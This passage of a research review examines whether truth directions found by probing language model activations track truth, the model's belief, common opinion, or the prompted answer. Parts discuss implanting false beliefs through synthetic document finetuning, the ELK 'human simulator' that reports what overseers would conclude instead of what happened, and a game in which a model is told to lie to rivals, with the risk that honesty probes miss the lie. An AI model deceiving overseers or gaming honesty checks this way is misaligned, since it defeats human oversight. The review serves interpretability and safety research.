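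A sum of separate directions may be good enough for detecting falsehoods if the training data cover the cases that matter, but it is a bigger problem for editing. In the model with separate directions, changing the false statement about subject B at (0, −1) into the true one at (0, 1) takes a step of (0, 2). Adding the joint direction (2, 2) instead gives (2, 1), which has a large component for subject A that no statement about B has. This may be why most domain-specific directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers in Ying and colleagues' steering experiment, while the general direction slightly worsened it.

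## Telling truth from the model's own belief

The truth and belief readings predict different scores only where the model is wrong or doesn't know the answer. Researchers can create such cases by training a model to believe falsehoods, or they can look for existing errors and gaps in its knowledge. They also need to check that the signal comes from the model rather than the probe, because a probe trained on correct labels might work out answers that the model never reaches.

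### What would make a direction a belief

The four requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like representation are easiest to understand through examples.

| Requirement | In brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right where the model should know | "Paris is the capital of France" scores high |
| Coherence | Consistent across logic and rephrasing | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" score alike |
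| Uniformity | The same for every subject | A direction that works for the locations of cities also works for the sizes of numbers, without a change of sign |
| Use | Guides the model's output | Pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain |

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's beliefs to be accurate, even though beliefs can be false. They compare identifying these beliefs to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and can identify mistakes only after that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring instead that the beliefs be reasonable given the training text, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the high-quality internet.

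*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tests models against the four requirements using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, although such a probe can also succeed by adding up separate directions. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly identifies a belief by the role it plays in a system.

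Even if a direction met all four requirements, we would not know whether it encodes truth or the model's belief. The accuracy requirement covers only questions that the model should get right, where its beliefs should match the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein put off systematically false beliefs until a method has been shown to work on true ones.

One might also object that belief does not require an internal representation. Decision theorists can derive a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences, and people explained each other's behaviour by their beliefs long before brain scans existed. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, and look inside models partly because behaviour offers little evidence. That reason is somewhat weaker now that researchers can give models tools and practical tasks and watch what they do. For instance, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman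 and Toni, 2026) studies whether models' choices between pairs of profiles reflect a systematic decision structure.

If the objection is right, a model may have beliefs even if researchers can't find a belief direction in it, but they would then have no direction to edit. The choice of target therefore depends on whether some direction matches the beliefs that the model's behaviour reveals.

### Training falsehoods into a model

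Training a model to believe a false claim should raise that claim's score if the truth direction tracks the model's beliefs, and leave it low if the direction tracks truth.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained 24 false claims into Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one at a time, using a method called *synthetic document finetuning*. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote a detailed description of a world where the claim is true, then a large set of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

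They first checked whether the models behaved as if they believed the claims. In tasks such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, the models generally relied on the false claim unless it was blatantly absurd. Telling a model that its training had included something false, and to reason from first principles, lowered its belief only slightly. The models also held to most of the claims through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

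Slocum and colleagues then fitted a standard truth probe on the edited model's activations, using general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted claims. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe scored the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Most implants passed, except for the most absurd ones. This is strong evidence against the strict truth reading, because the scores reversed while the facts stayed the same.

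The reversal of the probe's scores in the edited model is weaker evidence that the probe tracks belief. Slocum and colleagues also gave the unedited model a system prompt that argued for the false claim, and the scores reversed in much the same way. But the prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged, and Slocum and colleagues conclude that these models had not genuinely believed it. A direction that encoded settled belief should have distinguished a claim the model had absorbed from one it was only going along with. The standard probe may instead track whatever the model is treating as true at the moment.

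In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any direction could tell the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They trained 20 false and 20 true claims into Llama-3.1-8B and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They fitted probes on 59 of these 60 subjects, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false, and tested the probes on the one left out.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probes detect it? |
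|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

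For the blatant falsehoods, the probe results match the models' behaviour. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. The subtle falsehoods are more puzzling, because the models defended them fairly well and the probes still picked them out. Some trace of the original fact might survive in the activations, which would fit the strict truth reading. The probes might also have detected side effects of the training. When Slocum and colleagues examined one of the probes, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The researchers used the implanted true claims to control for such effects, but they still warn that a model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim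 that a probe can distinguish from genuine knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues fitted their probe after the training, so the training may have changed what the probe learned to detect. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, avoided this by fitting a direction on the original Qwen3-32B and leaving it unchanged. They fitted it with statements about cities and translations and their negations. They then trained copies of the model on four sets of documents about people who use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks and settings but differed in what most users want: to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own legitimate goals, or just to get a task done.

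For each trained model, claims from its own documents scored higher on the frozen direction than the competing claims did. The sentences were the same for every model, so wording cannot explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues also report that the effect held when they negated the claims. This counts against the explanation that the direction detects familiar phrases, since a claim and its negation share nearly all their words. However, the claims about users have no settled truth value, so this experiment shows that the direction responds to what a model has learned, but not that its scores will go against a known fact. Slocum and colleagues' cake experiment provides that evidence.

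Another way of reading activations does seem to distinguish falsehoods a model has absorbed from ones that only appear in the prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" came up in Qwen3-8B. These words came up much more when the prompt stated a false fact than when it stated no fact. They rarely came up in a copy of the model trained on documents about that fact, although they still did for other false facts. In some of these comparisons, the model was processing text written by another model, which could itself have made the words come up more. But the results were similar when it processed only the prompt.

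Sutradhar and Roger tried to build a single model that believes any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document. On simple questions about facts outside the training data, the share of answers that relied on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9 to 86 per cent. They then rewarded the model for using the fact without citing its source, which raised belief on some tests to the level of a model trained on that fact alone. But this reward was similar to their measure of belief, and they warn that training against such a measure makes the measure harder to trust. Rewarding a model for its score on a truth direction would make that score harder to trust for the same reason.

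None of these experiments separates the model's own belief from common opinion. Forty thousand documents that treat 450°F as normal are also evidence that people generally bake cakes at 450°F, so a direction that encoded common opinion should change too.

### Where the model is ignorant or mistaken

Gaps in a model's knowledge provide a test that needs no extra training. The table shows the score that a true statement should get.

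| What the model makes of the statement | Truth reading | Belief reading |
|---|---|---|
| It knows that the statement is true | high | high |
| It has no information either way | high | middling |
| It mistakenly takes the statement to be false | high | low |

Vicidomini measured how well a single truth direction works on facts a model is less likely to know. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction's AUROC was 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce. It was 0.792 on CounterFact, a dataset that includes obscure facts such as the native language of a minor historical figure. The model correctly completed only 32 per cent of a sample of CounterFact facts.

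The drop is about as large as the belief reading predicts, while the strict truth reading gives no reason to expect one. Suppose a direction gives high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones for the 32 per cent of facts the model knows, and middling scores to everything else. If we pick a true and a false statement at random, the probability that the model knows about neither is 0.68² = 0.46, and in that case their ranking is random. In all other cases the ranking is correct, so the AUROC should be 1 − 0.46/2 = 0.77.

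The calculation is rough. It ignores facts that the model has wrong, which should lower the score further if the direction tracks the model's belief. But 32 per cent is a lower bound on the share of facts the model knows, because it may know a fact and still continue the sentence differently. A probe that used the whole activation reached 0.854 on the same data, which by the same formula would require the model to know 46 per cent of the facts.

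Vicidomini concludes instead that truth spreads over more dimensions when the model has learned less about the facts. His evidence is that the gap between the whole-activation probe and the single direction grew from 0.051 on the common facts to 0.062 on CounterFact. With only 45 pairs of common facts, an increase of 0.011 is too small to support this conclusion.

If a direction encodes belief, statements about things a model has never encountered should fall between true and false along it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and labeled a third set "neither" because it was about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They also let standard probes abstain by counting the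 answer as "neither" when a statistical procedure could not narrow a statement down to exactly one of "true" and "false".

The standard probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, so their scores do not reliably measure how strongly a model believes something. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that even a score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the model may be unsure or the probe may have failed to find the relevant information. They trace part of the problem to the labels. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no belief about it, and a probe trained to label the statement false is learning what people know.

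Their method fits three directions, each separating one class from the other two, and uses every token instead of only the last. It outperformed the standard probes, including on datasets absent from training. Steering affected correct continuations more than random ones, and this gap was larger along the method's "true" direction (0.439 on a standardised scale) than along a mass-mean direction (0.155).

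Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the "true" and "false" directions are not exact opposites, and conclude that truth and falsehood do not lie on a single line. This does not follow from the angle alone, because adding a third class can stop the two directions from being opposites. Suppose that true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 1), so that true and false differ only in the first entry. If each direction runs from the average of the other two classes, it is (1.5, −0.5) for true statements and (−1.5, −0.5) for false ones. The cosine between these is −0.8, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1.

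Invented names also differ from real facts that a model doesn't know. A probe could recognise "Staakess" as an unfamiliar string without detecting that the model has no belief about where it is, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their stand-ins need further validation. True and false statements about real but obscure cities would make a better test, if the model's answers showed that it was guessing.

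Confident mistakes show even more clearly than ignorance whether a direction tracks truth or the model's own belief. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divide a model's factual errors into two kinds. Some come from strong but misleading associations learned in training, as when a model that has often seen two names together wrongly connects them. Others have no basis in what the model has learned. Standard detection methods could find the second kind, which had distinctive activations, but failed on the first, whose activations largely overlapped with those of correct answers. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it says is true.

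This result is bad for detecting errors, but it is what we would expect if the direction tracks what the model believes and the model believes its mistakes. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the direction tracks only whether the model is recalling something or making it up. Testing the direction on statements the model reads would separate these explanations better than testing it on the model's own answers, because a false statement in the input can contradict something the model remembers well.

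### Whether the signal is the model's own

Some researchers took it as a sign of concealed knowledge when a probe was right and the model's output was wrong. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early models. In their illustration, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 as the answer to whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct. They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

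- In *confabulation*, the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- In *heterogeneity*, the probe does better on some questions and the model's output on others.
- In what earlier work called *deception*, the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong.

Only the third kind of disagreement suggests that the model has information it does not express. It was common on just one of the three datasets, where the probe also made many errors. On the other two, disagreements mostly arose when the probe or the output was uncertain. The probes' main advantage was that their confidence matched how often they were right. The probes had also been trained on many labelled examples, while the model had seen none. When Liu, Casper and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points.

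Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a more careful definition of concealed knowledge. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers, score every answer, and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer outscores the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the probe gives a higher average K than any score based on the output. Gekhman and colleagues tried three output scores. Two measure how likely the model is to produce the answer, with and without a correction for length. The third is the probability that the model replies "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct.

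Their example question is which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These scores are from Gemma-2-9B and leave out the length-corrected score.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
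| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma-2-9B, 48 per cent for Mistral-7B and 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 per cent. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

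These are the best results so far for the strict truth reading, but they still fall well short of it. When Gekhman and colleagues always included the correct answer among the candidates, the probe ranked it first only 32 per cent of the time. A direction that encoded truth would have picked it every time. The probe's advantage also depends on how researchers question the model. The model always showed more knowledge when judging an answer than when producing one, and each question appeared in only one wording, so other phrasings might have reduced the probe's advantage further.

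The probe had labelled training data, which the output scores lacked. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no person, product or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the probe could not have memorised the answers. It could still have learned to combine clues that the model computes but never combines itself. The same applies to *Revealing economic facts* (2025), in which linear models fitted on activations, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's own text did. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use information before it counts as a belief, and these results show only that the information is present.

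A probe might also succeed by recognising easy questions, which has little to do with the model's own state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct with baselines that use only features of the prompt, such as subject and question type. The activations added 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, which was within the noise. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, which a model need not represent.

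Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Masked by Consensus*, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, they fitted one probe on Llama's activations for the question and others on the other models' activations. If Llama's activations contain information about what Llama knows that the other models' activations lack, the probe fitted on Llama should do better.

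On the full test sets, a model's own probe had no reliable advantage over its peers' probes. Gemma's probe was somewhat better than its peers' at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best of the peers' for predicting other models' success, so they may just be more informative about questions in general. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the private information was hard to detect because the models agreed so often. They were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so a sign that Gemma would succeed was also a sign that Llama would.

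They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own probe now beat the best peer probe, closing about 5 per cent of the gap between the peer probe's score and a perfect score. The advantage appeared at roughly layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth, which is consistent with the model retrieving its own memories. The same test showed no advantage in mathematics. Most of what such probes detect is therefore not specific to the model, although a small part is for factual questions.

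Ashuach and colleagues read the activations before the model answered, so their probes predicted the model's success rather than the truth of a statement. Researchers could make the same comparison with a truth direction by giving two models statements on which their plain answers differ. If the direction fitted on Llama encodes Llama's beliefs, it should be better than any probe on Gemma's activations at predicting which of those statements Llama accepts.

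## Telling the model's belief from common human opinion

The experiments that trained false claims into models did not settle whether a truth direction tracks what the model believes or what people commonly believe. The two are hard to separate because people wrote most of the text that models learn from and also supply the true and false labels that researchers use to fit probes.

The standard datasets add to the problem by avoiding disputed facts. Marks and Tegmark say this is why they cannot separate truth from common belief. Even one of their messier test sets favours consensus. It comes from CommonClaim, a collection of statements that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled, but includes only those on which the labellers agreed.

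### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how a system trained on human labels could learn to report what people would conclude. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions about the vault. To train the reporter, people label simple scenarios by whether the diamond is still there.

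Two very different reporters would have identical losses in training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Suppose a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. The training scenarios include no such cases because people would label them wrongly.

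*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the analogy to language models. Their "camera" is the process that turns events in the world into internet text and then into training data. To predict that text well, a model needs to represent both the world and the people who write about it.

The same problem arises for truth probes. Suppose one probe tracks the model's beliefs and another tracks common opinion. Each assigns a probability of 0.9 to statements it classifies as true and 0.1 to the rest. The loss for each statement is −ln p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the statement's label. The table shows the average loss over 1,000 training statements, assuming the model is right about all of them.

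| Training data | Belief probe | Common-opinion probe |
|---|---|---|
| Only uncontroversial statements | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 20 misconceptions included, which the labellers share and mark as true | 0.149 | 0.105 |
| 20 misconceptions included, which the labellers mark as false | 0.105 | 0.149 |

In the first row, training favours neither probe, even though the belief probe gives "Humans use only ten per cent of their brains" a score of 0.1 and the common-opinion probe gives it 0.9. In the second row, training favours the common-opinion probe because of the labellers' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about the human simulator, which accurately reproduces people's errors.

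The third row suggests using labels from better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. They object that a reporter could simulate a better-informed person who would have spotted the trick. Similarly, correct labels on misconceptions count against a probe that tracks popular opinion but not against one that tracks expert opinion, since experts also reject the claim about the brain.

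Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe any consistent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their reporter can also do much more than a linear probe can. One counterexample in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick a world consistent with the video. A linear probe can only add up numbers that the model has already computed, so it cannot do that or simulate a person. The argument therefore applies to truth directions only if the model itself represents what people think, in a form that a linear probe can read.

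Some evidence suggests that models represent other people's mistakes. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), linear probes on six models predicted which of 23 misconceptions led to an answer to a mathematics question. They were right 41 to 47 per cent of the time, more than four times as often as always guessing the most common misconception. Part of this accuracy may come from the wording of the questions and answers.

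### Searching without human labels

CCS, a method developed by Burns and colleagues, may help distinguish a model's belief from human opinion, because it uses no human labels that could bias it towards the latter. Burns guessed in 2022 that the models of the time might represent only what a person would say is true. He expected models that knew more than people to represent their own view as well, and expected this to be one of only a few truth-like features in them.

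Burns suggested picking out the model's belief from these candidates by testing them on questions that the model can answer but no person can. A direction for the model's belief should score answers to these questions as clearly true or false, while a direction for human opinion should give them middling scores.

Roger's analysis, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, partly supports this. A single CCS probe trained on many datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS was finding something the datasets share. But there may be far more candidates than Burns hoped, because sums of the twenty directions Roger found often worked too. If each direction can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

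Roger also checked whether the probes had a low CCS loss on new questions. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4 has a loss of (0.4 − 0.6)² + 0.4² = 0.2. Trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this, because they often judged both answers to a question true or both false. The logical consistency that was supposed to identify truth did not reliably hold for questions outside the training data.

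Roger concluded that nobody yet knew whether the shared feature was the model's belief, and Burns agreed. They disagreed about whether the twenty directions were really different, but the datasets could not show who was right, because two directions that differ only on popular misconceptions would give the same answers about film reviews and everyday common sense. Testing all twenty on misconceptions would have been more informative.

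Later results weaken Burns's proposal. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. They asked Llama-3.1-8B about accuracy, but almost every method they tried, including CCS, produced answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. A search without labels will find human opinion if that is the most prominent feature, even if the search has no built-in preference for it. Canavan and colleagues name human beliefs as one feature that might be more prominent than truth, though they did not test this.

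They also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The probes were roughly as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. A common-opinion direction might therefore give confident scores even where people have no opinion, in which case Burns's way of recognising it would fail.

### Why a truth direction might form

Whether a truth direction encodes the model's belief or common human opinion may depend on why models develop such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict the rest of a page better if it registers whether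 the earlier claims were true.

Their evidence from real text is weak. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a minister did not resign would contain a "false" event, so the figure is poor evidence of whether false claims cluster together.

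The hypothesis is easier to study in a toy model. Each training example has a subject, an answer, a second subject and a second answer, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise, both are random. If there are very many possible answers, a model that knows which kind of example it is reading saves, on the second answer, an average of

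H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The saving is 1 bit if half the examples are true, and about 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a model with a single layer can detect a false example. Its weights add the subject's usual answer and the answer's usual subject, and subtract the original subject and answer. These terms cancel when "capital of France" is followed by "Paris", but all four remain when it is followed by "Rome".

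The model then rescales the activation to a fixed length, a step called *normalization* (unrelated to the CCS step of that name). Suppose each of the four terms has length 1, and so does the rest of the activation, which includes the prediction for the second answer. After a true statement, only the rest remains, and its length stays at 1. After a false one, the total length is √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24, so rescaling shrinks the rest to 1/2.24 ≈ 0.45. This weakens the prediction, and the model spreads its probability over more answers. Components that are the same in every example shrink too, and a linear probe can detect this. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, no linear probe could separate true from false in this model.

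A fuller version of the model, trained with ρ = 0.99, learned in two phases. It memorised the correct answers within the first 1,000 batches of examples, and a linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. At roughly the same time, the model started giving the memorised answer a lower probability when the first statement was false. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same phases. But each was trained on only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show that the direction would apply to other types.

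Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on statements about which language a person speaks. Putting two false sentences before the statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable. Adding the mass-mean truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise the correct answer's probability again. This fits their hypothesis, but the model might also have been copying a pattern of wrong answers.

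### Truth or the majority of the text

In the toy model, the "true" answer is the one that usually follows a subject in the training data. If 99 per cent of the examples had given Rome as the capital of France, the model would have memorised Rome, and the same mechanism would have marked "Paris" as false. The mechanism therefore tracks agreement with the majority of the training text, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge.

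Their mechanism still favours the model's belief over public opinion to some extent, because it compares a statement with the answer the model has stored. If most people accept the claim about the brain but most of the text that discusses it debunks it, a model could store the claim as false. The mechanism would then give the claim a low score despite its popularity, so the direction would match the majority of the text rather than the majority of people.

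Training might also favour truth for reasons other than frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0 per cent. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8 per cent, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the length of the solutions. Models preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons when 60 per cent of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent did.

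Popular misconceptions resemble the consistent false rules in Krestnikov's experiments more than the random errors, because people repeat the same false claim. If his results carry over, training on text does little to protect a model from a misconception that most of the text presents as true. But his models slightly favored the truth over one consistent false rule, and the largest had only about three billion parameters. He studied the models' outputs and did not look for truth directions.

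### Designing a misconception test

Misconceptions that a model sees through can separate its beliefs from common opinion. Suppose a direction responds to both, so that a statement's score is

score = a·m + b·c

where m is +1 if the model accepts the statement and −1 if it rejects it, and c is the same for most people. The last two columns show two invented directions.

| Statement | Model accepts it | Most people accept it | Score | a = 2, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 2 |
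|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bats can fly | yes | yes | a + b | 3 | 3 |
| Bats can see | yes | no | a − b | 1 | −1 |
| Bats are blind | no | yes | b − a | −1 | 1 |
| Bats lay eggs | no | no | −a − b | −3 | −3 |

The standard datasets contain only statements like those in the first and last rows, where the two directions give identical scores. The middle rows show which influence is stronger. An AUROC near 1 on such pairs means belief dominates, and one near 0 means common opinion does. A result near 0.5 could mean the two are equally strong, or that the direction carries little information about these statements. Fitting a second probe on similar pairs would show whether the model's activations contain that information.

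The tester needs evidence that the model rejects each misconception. Von Klinski and colleagues ran a similar check in their work on lie detectors, sampling five answers to each question from the default assistant and discarding questions it answered incorrectly. Varying the wording would also be sensible, because *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that models endorsed more myths when the prompt came from a believer than from a sceptic.

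The same study suggests that there are many suitable misconceptions. With neutral prompts, four models endorsed between 8 and 24 per cent of the myths, while two groups of people endorsed 51 and 63 per cent. One of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, endorsed 22 per cent, and its weights are public, so researchers can read its activations.

The model must also have learned that people believe the misconception. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect a common-opinion direction to score it highly. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. The two answers differed about 10 per cent of the time. Statements that a model rejects but predicts most people would accept are suitable for this test, provided that a survey confirms that most people do accept them.

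A direction might also track how plausible a statement sounds, and so score "Bats are blind" highly because the phrase is familiar. The tester should therefore compare misconceptions with equally familiar truths, for instance by matching them on the probability the model gives to their text. The training data should contain no misconceptions, because a probe could otherwise learn to recognise famous myths and give them low scores without tracking what the model believes about anything else.

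### What TruthfulQA can contribute

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced *TruthfulQA* in 2021 to test whether models repeat human falsehoods. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics, most of them about false beliefs or common misconceptions. It is therefore a useful source of statements for the third row of the table. A misconception can separate a model's beliefs from common opinion only if the model does not share it, so *TruthfulQA* may be more useful now than in 2021, when larger models tended to give less truthful answers.

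A high score on TruthfulQA alone is not enough, though. The questions were not chosen to match false answers with equally familiar true ones, so style or familiarity could raise a probe's score. *HalluLens* also warns that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date, so a tester would have to check them.

TruthfulQA is a poor choice for training the probe. The popular answer to its questions is usually wrong, so a probe can succeed by learning the opposite of common opinion, and it would then reject true and widely believed statements such as "Bats can fly". The probe that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA was barely better than guessing on other datasets. This shows that success on TruthfulQA can depend on features that don't work elsewhere, although the probe's answers were not completely reversed.

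One result on TruthfulQA is encouraging for methods that don't use human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a model label answers as true or false by searching for a logically consistent set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. Training on these labels was competitive with training on human labels. The method should have done badly if common opinion had been the most natural way for the model to label the answers. But the method uses the model's output probabilities, so the result does not show what a direction in the activations encodes.

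A short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that runs the full misconception test on a truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues come close. They use statements that people believed in past eras and find that a probe for those beliefs is nearly at right angles to their truth probe.

Even a direction that passes might encode expert opinion, since experts reject popular misconceptions too. Ruling this out would require questions that the model can answer better than experts, such as whether a theorem is true when the model has proved it and nobody has yet read the proof. More everyday tasks could at least separate the model's judgement from that of ordinary people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the paper behind Wen and colleagues' post, describes a task at which models far outperform people, which is judging which of two blog posts is more likely to be by a man. Human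 annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time. If a model consistently gives the right answer where the annotators are wrong, a direction for its beliefs should match its answers rather than theirs.

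## Telling belief from the answer the prompt calls for

In ordinary data, the true answer is also the prescribed one, so a probe may learn either. When a model's instructions or training call for a lie, a direction for the model's belief would give the lie a low score, but a direction for the prescribed answer would give it a high score. An honesty check that used the second direction would miss the lie.

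### The ally and the rival

In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, the system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the bit, and gives a code for the reply, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1. The model should reply with a single letter, telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each trial has four labels.

| Label | Ally trial | Rival trial |
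|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter (0 if it is alphabetically the first of the two, 1 if the second) | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Model's actual answer | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The probe reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies, so it could easily detect which letter is coming next. Changing the code on every trial prevents the letter from revealing the answer.

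On ally trials, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so fitting a probe to either label produces the same probe. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true one, so the AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer sum to 1. If each trial whose true bit is 1 is paired with each trial whose true bit is 0, the AUROC for truth is the share of pairs in which the first trial scores higher. The AUROC for the prescribed answer is the share in which the second scores higher, and a tie counts half towards each. Suppose the trials with a true bit of 1 score −2 and 1, and those with a true bit of 0 score 0 and 3. The first trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs (1 against 0), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

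A "truth probe" with an AUROC near 0 on rival trials predicts the prescribed answer almost perfectly, so the low score alone does not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

### Fitting on both kinds of trial

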